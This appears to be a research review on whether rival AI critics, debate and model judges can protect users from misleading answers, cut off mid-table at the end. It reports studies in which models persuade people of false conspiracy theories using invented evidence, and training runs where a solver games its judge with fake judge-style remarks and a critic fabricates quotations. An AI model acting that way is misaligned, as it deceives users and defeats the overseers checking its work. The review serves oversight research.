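Users would not need a critic if they noticed which engines misled them and stopped listening to those engines. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using psychology students and 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts. Each student answered all the questions, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Debate researchers call this arrangement consultancy and use it as a comparison condition. In the first four conversations, the AI was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

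The table shows how often students adopted the AI's answer in that fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Did students learn the right answer after each conversation? | AI previously always right | AI previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

The first two experiments ended on a question the student was unsure about, which explains the very high figures. The third ended on the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Of the students who had been getting feedback, 21% gave way to a previously unreliable AI. Without feedback, 48% gave way, and the AI's record made no significant difference.

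Students in the second experiment followed the unreliable AI's advice even though they had some idea that it was worse. When asked afterwards how often each AI had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the unreliable one 4.0 on average and the reliable one 3.0. Trust also started high and fell only with evidence of errors, so people may trust a new engine before it has proved reliable.

The students were young, came from one university department and discussed puzzles that the team had chosen because people often get them wrong. Conversations in the first experiment averaged little more than a minute. People might take more care over their own health or money, but they rarely get feedback as quick and clear as the students did. Someone who takes the supplement every night may not find out for months that it is damaging their liver, and even then may not connect the damage with the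 answer.

A critic's objection could supply the missing feedback. But the students knew that the feedback they got was correct, while a user who sees Engine B's objection still has to decide whether to believe it.

Publishing an engine's accuracy may not be enough either. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people given information about an AI's accuracy estimated it better, with an average error of about 14 points instead of 18, but they used its recommendations in much the same way. Labels also made no significant difference to persuasion in an experiment reported in PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, where policy messages moved support by 9.74 points on average. The messages were labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human expert or left unlabelled.

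### Whether truth persuades better

Proponents of AI debate hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A weaker hope is that an AI arguing for the truth will persuade more people than one arguing for a falsehood. Early results looked promising. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo talked to 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory, and their belief fell by about 20%. But the experiment did not test how well the AI could persuade people to believe a conspiracy theory.

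Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested how well AI can persuade people for and against conspiracy theories. Their 3,996 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its likelihood from 0 to 100. An AI then argued either for or against the theory. In the three experiments with GPT-4o, fact-checking classed 91% of the theories as false, so arguing against one nearly always meant arguing for the truth. Except where noted in the table, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence.

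| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

When the AI was free to lie, truth had no consistent advantage. In the first experiment, people who talked to the AI that promoted the theory even rated that AI as more informative and its arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more.

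GPT-5.2 was the exception among the newer models. When told to promote a theory, it mostly argued against it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. The developer's choices protected users better than the users' own judgment did.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut the rise in belief when it argued for a conspiracy theory by almost two thirds, but barely affected the fall when it argued against one. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model gave up arguing for the theory and argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's. False claims therefore seem to matter more here than they did for political issues, perhaps because there are true arguments for and against a reasonable policy, but fewer for a false conspiracy theory. Selected facts could still persuade people, since belief in the theory rose by 11.5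 points in the quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations with the most accurate claims. Engine A's answer about the supplement also misleads by selecting facts.

Debunking did better on some other measures. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Debunking also had much more influence on what people said they would post online. It reduced the proportion willing to share a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points, while Claude and Grok, when arguing for a theory, raised it by less than nine points.

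How much being right helps an AI persuade also depends on what the listener already knows. In Jones and colleagues' first two experiments, the first conversation was about a question the student felt sure about. The AI won students over 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On questions that left students unsure, being right gave the AI no advantage. People consult answer engines mostly about things they don't know, where being right helped the AI least.

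### What a later correction can undo

Costello and colleagues couldn't ethically leave people with false beliefs, so everyone who had heard the case for a theory also received a correction. These participants first read a notice that the AI might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood it. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then went through the earlier conversation with them and rebutted its false claims.

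In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started. With standard GPT-4o, belief fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below the start. One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour, reached 99% after the misleading conversation and ended at 10%. In the experiment with newer models, a corrective conversation didn't reverse what people had learned from hearing the case against a theory.

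This is the most encouraging result for a panel, but the conditions were close to ideal. The corrector had the whole conversation and the first AI's secret instructions, which showed what to look for. The first AI could not reply. Participants had just read an official notice that they had probably been misled, and that notice alone may explain some of the fall in belief. Costello and colleagues also measured belief straight after the correction, so the result doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

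A panel would usually correct an answer with a short note, which is likely to be less persuasive than a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that talking to an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from the same model. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, conversations persuaded students 42% of the time, while a one-line hint from the AI did so only 17% of the time. A note that gives reasons should do better than a bare hint, but it may have to counter a ten-minute conversation with the misleading engine.

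Corrections may also work less well on people who are already committed to a theory. Costello and colleagues' 2026 participants were all unsure of theirs. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) drew on transcripts from the 2024 experiment with believers and found that the most invested often resisted. Some dismissed the chatbot as naive, including one who told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker."

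## Experiments on people who hear more than one AI

If a single AI can persuade people of false claims, a second AI that argues back might protect them. Researchers have tested this mostly through debates, in which a person reads both sides and picks an answer. People have usually judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing one AI adviser that is right half the time. But most answer engines are right more often than that, so a panel of them may not have the same advantage over a single engine.

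### How the experiments work

In a typical experiment, a judge gets a question with two possible answers, one right and one wrong. In the debate condition, two debaters argue for opposite answers. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. The judge then chooses an answer and usually rates their confidence in it.

Always believing the consultant gives a judge 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. To do better, the judge has to notice when the consultant is defending something false. If both conditions allow the same amount of text, any extra accuracy in the debates should come from having an opponent.

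Some experiments also ask judges for their answers beforehand. This matters when people already have opinions on the subject. A final accuracy of 70% is a good result if the judges started at 50% and a bad one if they started at 80%.

### Stories the judge cannot read

Early results were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, had people write one argument for each answer to questions about long texts. Reading the arguments didn't make judges more accurate. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments by professional writers. Judges had up to five minutes for each question and could consult the text. They answered correctly 74.8% of the time with only the text and some extracts, and 72.2% when they also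 read the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Perhaps the arguments added little for judges who could look things up themselves.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, therefore hid the text from the judge. The debaters read a science-fiction story and could show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The stories were invented, so the judge couldn't fall back on general knowledge. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, although the debates were about a third shorter.

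The debaters in those sessions were people, most of them from New York University's debate team. When GPT-4 argued instead, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Michael and colleagues also examined why judges of the human debates made errors. In 46% of the errors, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In a third, the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so neither debater could respond to the judge's final reasoning. A panel that allows one critique and one reply would end every dispute about as early.

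A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which used the same kind of hidden story. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model without access to the story picked the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

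Two of their other findings support using a panel. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who read a finished transcript, so users may not need to question the engines themselves. In tests with model judges, making the debaters more persuasive raised accuracy because the honest side gained more than the dishonest side, whereas making a lone consultant more persuasive lowered it. Engines that learn to please users might therefore do less harm if each has a capable opponent.

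The model judges were less accurate than the human ones. GPT-4 Turbo judged correctly 76% of the time after debates and 54% after consultancies. It also did worse when debaters could not show verified quotations. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence, since a dishonest debater could otherwise invent a story in which the wrong answer was right. A panel's software can also verify quotations, but the sources may be unreliable, whereas the story the debaters quoted from was true by definition.

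### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied claims about COVID-19, which people have strong feelings about, unlike an obscure science-fiction story. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge the claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, with reference sources to cite. Each session had three rounds and lasted about 11 minutes, and the judge could ask questions. The team analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

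The table shows the percentage of correct judgments.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups. The improvements given in the paper's abstract, 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptics, compare final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after consultancy. The difference is large for mainstream judges mainly because consultancy made them less accurate. For sceptics, it is too small to rule out chance.

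When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 39.5% of mainstream judges kept it, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. The reason isn't clear, but the sceptics may have been warier of an authoritative-sounding adviser. Both groups began with similar accuracy, so the mainstream judges' general views hadn't given them much of an advantage on these specific claims.

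Consultancy also made people too sure of themselves. Mainstream judges who started wrong and stayed wrong gained 20 points of confidence after a consultancy and 10 after a debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. People scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a consultancy, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always reporting 50% confidence.

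Their results can also be divided by whether the consultant was right. Judges ended up with the correct answer about 84% of the time when the consultant defended the truth, and about 37% of the time when it defended a falsehood. Debate, at 70%, falls in between. If a single adviser is right with probability q, the expected accuracy of these judges is roughly

0.37 + 0.47q

which reaches 0.70 when q is also about 0.70. An adviser that was right more than 70% of the time would therefore have served them better than a debate did. Many answer engines probably exceed that on everyday questions.

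This doesn't rule out a panel. In the experiment, one debater always had to attack the right answer, whereas a critic on a panel can report that it found nothing wrong, and then the user keeps most of the benefit of a sound answer. But the calculation does show how much a panel depends on critics not objecting to sound answers, because a critic that objected to everything would turn every question into one of these debates.

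### Ten unfamiliar topics

Carro and colleagues chose ten topics on which people were likely to have only weak beliefs, including supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules, nuclear fusion and planets outside the solar system. The analysis covered 507 people, recruited online and split among five conditions. Each person first chose between two general statements about a topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

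In the debate conditions, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over the specific statements for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. In one debate about American policy in the 1970s, the honest side pointed out that Concorde had been in commercial service and that the United States had banned civil supersonic flights. Its opponent replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Everyone then chose again, and one group answered about a different specific claim on the same topic.

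| Condition | People | Right before (%) | Right after (%) | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, same claim afterwards | 92 | 41.3 | 57.6 | 58.2 | 67.9 |
| Debate, related claim afterwards | 89 | 50.6 | 58.4 | 53.1 | 57.1 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 57.4 | 73.4 |

Of the 92 people in the first row, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and four switched the other way, a statistically significant improvement. In the consultancy group, where each person heard a single adviser, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Their accuracy did not improve, but their confidence rose by 16 points.

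The improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% probably overstates what debate can do. The first debate group happened to start below chance and ten points below the consultancy group, which gave it more room to improve. At the end, 53 of its 92 members were right, compared with 39 of the 80 people who had talked to a consultant. A nine-point gap between groups this small could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.25). Two other groups also read debates and answered the same question again before discussing it with others. Across all three debate groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so ten points is a safer estimate of the improvement.

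The gain was larger among people who started with the wrong general belief. In the first debate group, their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, while accuracy among people with the right general belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was significant by itself. After the debate, most people with the wrong general belief still chose the wrong specific statement.

These judges ended up far less accurate than those in Khan and colleagues' experiment, who were right 88% of the time. The tasks differ too much to compare the results directly, but one likely reason is that the debaters had no verified quotations to show. A judge who didn't know whether Concorde had flown had only the two AIs' conflicting claims to go on. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves, without having experts in each field check them.

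Combining several judges' answers improved accuracy. Carro and colleagues took answers they had already collected, formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to more confident people raised the final figure to 65.3%, the highest in the study. That is 47 groups instead of 45, so most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the weighting. The votes were hypothetical, since participants did not know they had been grouped.

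Talking the debate over in small groups did not make people more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time beforehand and 62.2% afterwards, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. For notes attached to widely read answers, this favours collecting readers' ratings separately over letting them argue in a comment thread. Collecting ratings doesn't help with an answer that only one person sees.

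### When models judged the same debates

A model judge would be much cheaper than a human one, so it matters whether models learn as much from a debate as people do. Carro and colleagues gave their debates to several models without telling them what to believe.

| Judge | Right before debate (%) | Right after debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
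| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement in accuracy and the sharp drop for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Most of the facts were probably in the models' training data, so the models had less room to improve than the human judges and more room to get worse. Every model except Gemma still ended up more accurate than the human judges. On questions like these, a panel might do better to ask a strong model for its own answer than to have it judge an argument.

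The team also tried to imitate prejudiced judges by instructing models to hold a right or a wrong general belief. With the wrong belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told models both to answer from an assigned point of view and to change their minds if given good enough reasons, and different models may have balanced the two differently.

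Groups of model judges had trouble with conformity. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In groups of seven copies that didn't have to agree, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In groups of seven drawn from different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed groups also had varied personas, so the benefit may not come from the models alone, but the result fits the advice to build a panel from different engines.

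### When a second AI makes things worse

The second AI in a debate always disagrees with the first, but on a panel it might agree, and two experiments suggest that this agreement can do harm.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had an AI's explanation. The researchers told the third group that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. They had actually told that AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead.

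The rates at which people caught wrong answers follow approximately from the paper's averages.

| Help available | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Seconds per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | about 74% | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | about 81% | 33 |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | about 40% | 25 |

People with the AI explanation worked fastest and missed most of the errors. Their overall accuracy (80.8%) wasn't significantly lower than that of people with the full article (85.7%), because they also accepted nearly all the right answers. They didn't rate the explanations as especially trustworthy, but they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more than the other groups did, apparently because the second AI had approved its answers.

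This experiment, which did not test an honest critic, shows what can happen if the critic is lenient or shares the first engine's error, and users believe it has checked independently. If Engine C read Engine A's answer about the sleep supplement and endorsed it, the user could be worse off than with no panel.

The retrieved paragraphs are a promising alternative. They let people judge the evidence in less time than the full article took, but people who read them rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for the full article. When an answer drew on several parts of an article, people were most accurate with the full text. A critic's note could similarly quote the relevant passage from the six-month trial before giving its verdict. Somebody would still have to find that passage, and Irons and colleagues gave their search software the right article to search.

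The other warning comes from a Japanese study, *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), in which 480 people chatted with an AI that encouraged them to eat regular or balanced meals. For three quarters of them, a second AI called Yuu joined as a fellow listener. Yuu began by raising doubts. In some conversations it agreed with the first AI in the third of five turns, and in others it never did. Some participants also had a friendly chat with Yuu beforehand.

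In ratings made after the conversation, people reported that their own acceptance of the advice jumped at the turn where Yuu gave in. Among those who had chatted with Yuu beforehand, attitudes on a five-point scale moved 0.63 points further if Yuu was persuaded than if it held out. But a persuaded Yuu didn't move attitudes significantly further than the persuader did alone. Much of the difference arose because attitudes moved 0.36 points less when Yuu stayed sceptical than when the persuader was alone.

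In a panel, then, a single dissenting engine can weaken persuasion, which helps the user when Engine A is misleading them. But the advice in this experiment was to eat properly, so Yuu's doubts made people less receptive to sound advice. Public concessions carry a similar risk, because a user who sees Engine B drop its objection may also give way, even if the objection was right. A panel should therefore show the reason alongside any concession.

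### What the judges had that users lack

The debate experiments encouraged careful judging or selected for it. Michael and colleagues ranked their judges on a score that rose with the probability they gave the right answer. Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges and kept the 21 whose judgments and explanations were best. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and dropped those who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast. Someone deciding whether to buy a supplement has no score to maximise and may read only the first two lines of the answer. If they never open the exchange between the AIs, it may not help them, even if it would help an attentive judge.

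Judges also knew that exactly one of two statements was true and that each had an advocate. On a real panel, Engine A and Engine B may both be partly right, or all the engines may share an error. The researchers assigned the sides, so there was always a dissenter. In the experiments with AI debaters, the same model argued both sides and had no product to sell. The experiments therefore tested how people respond to an objection, not whether engines with different owners would raise one when they should.

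Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* quotes another objection from Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law. She points out that such tests use questions with clearly right or wrong answers, while many real questions are grey or need nuance. The supplement question is partly grey, because the liver results are factual but it takes judgement to decide whether a 6% risk at twice the labelled dose makes the labelled dose "unsafe". A debate might help someone with the facts and still leave them overconfident about that judgement.

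### The missing test

None of these studies shows an ordinary user a misleading answer followed by a rival engine's criticism of it. Debate judges hear both sides from the start, so they never have to give up a belief they have just formed from a persuasive answer. Costello and colleagues corrected conspiracy theories after the misleading conversation, but participants first read an official notice that the AI might have deceived them, and a critic on a panel lacks the authority of such a notice.

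In a direct test, people would ask an engine about something they want to know, and some would get a misleading answer. One group would see only the answer, another would also see a rival engine's short critique, and a third would see the critique and the first engine's reply. A fourth could see just the passage the critic relied on. Other people would get sound answers, some with mistaken objections, so that the researchers could count how many true beliefs people gave up after hearing from more than one engine. Reading the critique would be optional. The researchers would correct anyone they had misled, then check beliefs again some weeks later.

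Such an experiment would have to be larger than most of those above. Detecting a fall in false beliefs from 60% to 50%, with the usual 80% chance of success, takes about 390 people in each group, whereas Carro and colleagues' main debate group had 92.

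## Experiments on models that check other models

On a panel, models do most of the checking and often the judging too. Researchers can run these steps on thousands of questions without recruiting anybody, so the samples are much larger than in the experiments on people. But the questions are narrower, coming mostly from mathematics, programming, logic puzzles or multiple-choice exams, where a computer can mark the verdict.

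### Judging alone or after a debate

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended debate from reading comprehension to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. They took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and had Gemini 1.5 Pro argue both sides. The judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to another copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. It is harder for debate to improve on the judge's own answers.

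Debate passed that test when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see, except with Gemma as the judge. When everyone had the same information, only GPT-3.5 judged significantly better after a debate. Gemini 1.0 Pro judged about as well as it did without one. Gemma judged worse, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was no weaker than the debaters it was judging.

Judges did best when they could read the article themselves. A panel should therefore give its judge the six-month supplement trial, or at least the relevant pages, as well as Engine B's description of it.

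Kenton and colleagues also let the first speaker argue for its own choice of answer, which was right 71% to 88% of the time, depending on the task. When nobody opposed it, judges tended to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent that always had to object, they caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. The new mistakes offset the gains, so overall accuracy didn't rise, and for some judges it fell.

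### Critics that are free to agree

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree with the answer, as it could on a panel. The experiments extend their earlier paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model solves a problem. A second copy of it, the critic, reads the solution, decides whether it is right and argues for that view. A weaker model, usually from the same family, then judges the solution.

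The team scored judges by macro-F1, which rewards them for recognising both right and wrong solutions. For each of the two verdicts, F1 combines precision (how often the verdict is correct when the judge gives it) with recall (how many of the relevant solutions the judge finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions. If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything is 60.8% accurate. But its F1 is 0.756 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

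The table gives the judges' macro-F1 in four conditions. The logic problems are visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Solution alone | With solver's defence | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
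| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

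Compared with the solution alone, one critique raised the score by 0.14 to 0.19 in three rows and by 0.07 in a fourth. It made little or no difference in the other four. Elasky and colleagues count five successes because they compare full debate with the solver's defence. The extra success is gpt-oss on maths, where the defence had made the judge worse and the debate only returned it to its starting level.

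In the three successful pairings of the earlier paper, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved was 7 to 10 percentage points lower with debate than with consultancy. Encouragingly, the share of right solutions they rejected stayed roughly the same. When critics erred, they mostly endorsed a wrong solution rather than inventing a fault in a right one. On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant instead of a critic didn't produce the same gain, so the benefit didn't come just from using more computing power.

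*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes two conditions for success. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's argument instead of just summarising it. The team examined transcripts with correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. The successful judges had done so 78% to 100% of the time. The gpt-oss judge did so 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. The explanation is plausible but not well tested, because the paper covers only five pairings. The gain also depended on the instructions. A simpler prompt cut the larger Qwen judge's gain on code from 14.0 points to 7.3.

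Judges also had trouble recognising when the critic was wrong. The next table shows the judge's recall, roughly the share of solutions it classified correctly.

| Judge | When the critic was right | When the critic was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.78 | 0.52 |

Critics tend to be wrong on the harder problems, which explains part of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges mostly accepted the critic's view without checking it, even though they were instructed to verify the solution themselves. Judges like these would offer little protection against a mistaken objection, such as Engine C's warning about blood thinners. The panel would have to rely on good critics and on software that checks whether a cited page mentions the supplement.

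### What happens when engines train to win

All these experiments used models as their developers had released them. If panels became common, companies would have reason to train their engines to win disputes. That training can lead to judge hacking, a form of reward hacking (earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage).

Early results on debate training were positive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters had trained against each other. Training a lone consultant to persuade the judge did not produce a similar improvement.

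In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger model on harder problems. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts serve as the reward during training. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style maths problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. In the debate version, the solver model also played a critic, which earned the remaining share. The team used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a third version that rewarded correct answers directly.

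| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training on a judge's verdicts and training on known answers. More importantly, without a critic, the solver's accuracy fell after its peak while its reward kept rising. The solver had learned to add remarks that appeared to come from the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver didn't develop these tricks and its accuracy held up.

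The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every case, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

Even with the limit, training changed how the critic behaved. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. By the end it rarely did, and it had learned to quibble over ambiguous wording as well as point out real gaps. Instructing it to attack instead led to the same behaviour, which shows that the reward had overridden the prompt. A company that rewards its critic only for winning would therefore get one that almost never confirms that an answer is sound, whatever instructions the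 panel gives it. Counting false alarms in the panel's record would help only if the company also penalised them in training.

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to invent quotations from the solution and falsely claim that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often accepted these claims. A rebuttal from the solver made up for much of the judge's weakness, although rebuttals had not helped the normal judge. On a panel, software could catch the invented quotations before the judge read them.

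When Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster. A panel should therefore ask whether a particular objection is correct, not which engine gave the better answer. The team also found that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at maths. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses may be the same on every question. If many panels used the same judge, a trick learned on a few topics could work on most others.

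Kenton and colleagues also discuss another team's experiment, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They think the difference arose partly because that team's problems were too easy for its model, so the team had to restrict the model's reasoning. Both experiments show that answers can improve while a critic behaves badly. That may be enough for a developer who releases only the solver, but a panel's users would read the critic's objections.

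### The advantage of the last word

In the panel described earlier, Engine A replies to its critics, and its reply goes unanswered. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether speaking order matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged debates between four models on 145 moral questions and matters of opinion, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who needs to pass. Each pair of models had 290 debates in which one spoke first and the other could respond. If order made no difference, the second speaker would have won about half of them, but it won significantly more in five of the six pairings.

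In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that taking turns made judges no less accurate than having both sides speak at once. The two results are compatible. A judge who leans towards the second speaker will be right more often when that speaker is right and less often when it is wrong. Over many debates, these effects can cancel out and leave average accuracy unchanged. But they wouldn't cancel out on a panel, because the second speaker would always be the engine under criticism. Some sound objections would fail only because Engine A spoke last. To avoid this, both sides could write short closing statements at the same time, and the judge could read them in random order.

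Carro and colleagues also found that the judge gave the same verdict on a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating it. They take this as a sign that the judge's own opinions strongly influenced its verdicts. When a question has no agreed answer, the choice of judge may largely determine the outcome.

### How similar the engines' mistakes are

A panel also depends on its engines making different mistakes. Counting how often two models agree doesn't measure this, because accurate models agree mostly because both are right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance.

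Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure called error consistency, which takes chance into account:

k = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

A score of 0 means that the models match no more than chance would predict, and 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. Suppose the two models actually match on 94% of questions. Then

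k = (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67

With these figures, out of every 100 questions, both models are right on 87, both are wrong on 7, and only one is right on the other 6. When one model is wrong, the other is also wrong seven times out of ten, rather than the one in ten expected if their errors were independent.

Error consistency treats any two wrong answers as a match. On a panel, though, two different wrong answers are useful, because the contradiction warns the user that something is amiss. Goel and colleagues therefore developed a measure called CAPA, which counts only identical answers as a match and also uses the probability each model gives to each option. With four options, two wrong models would pick the same wrong one a third of the time by chance, so the expected match becomes

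0.81 + 0.01/3 = 0.813

If both models are certain of their answers and give the same wrong answer to six of the seven questions they both miss, the observed match is 0.93 and CAPA is about 0.63.

Kim and colleagues used a simpler measure. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
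|---|---|---|---|---|
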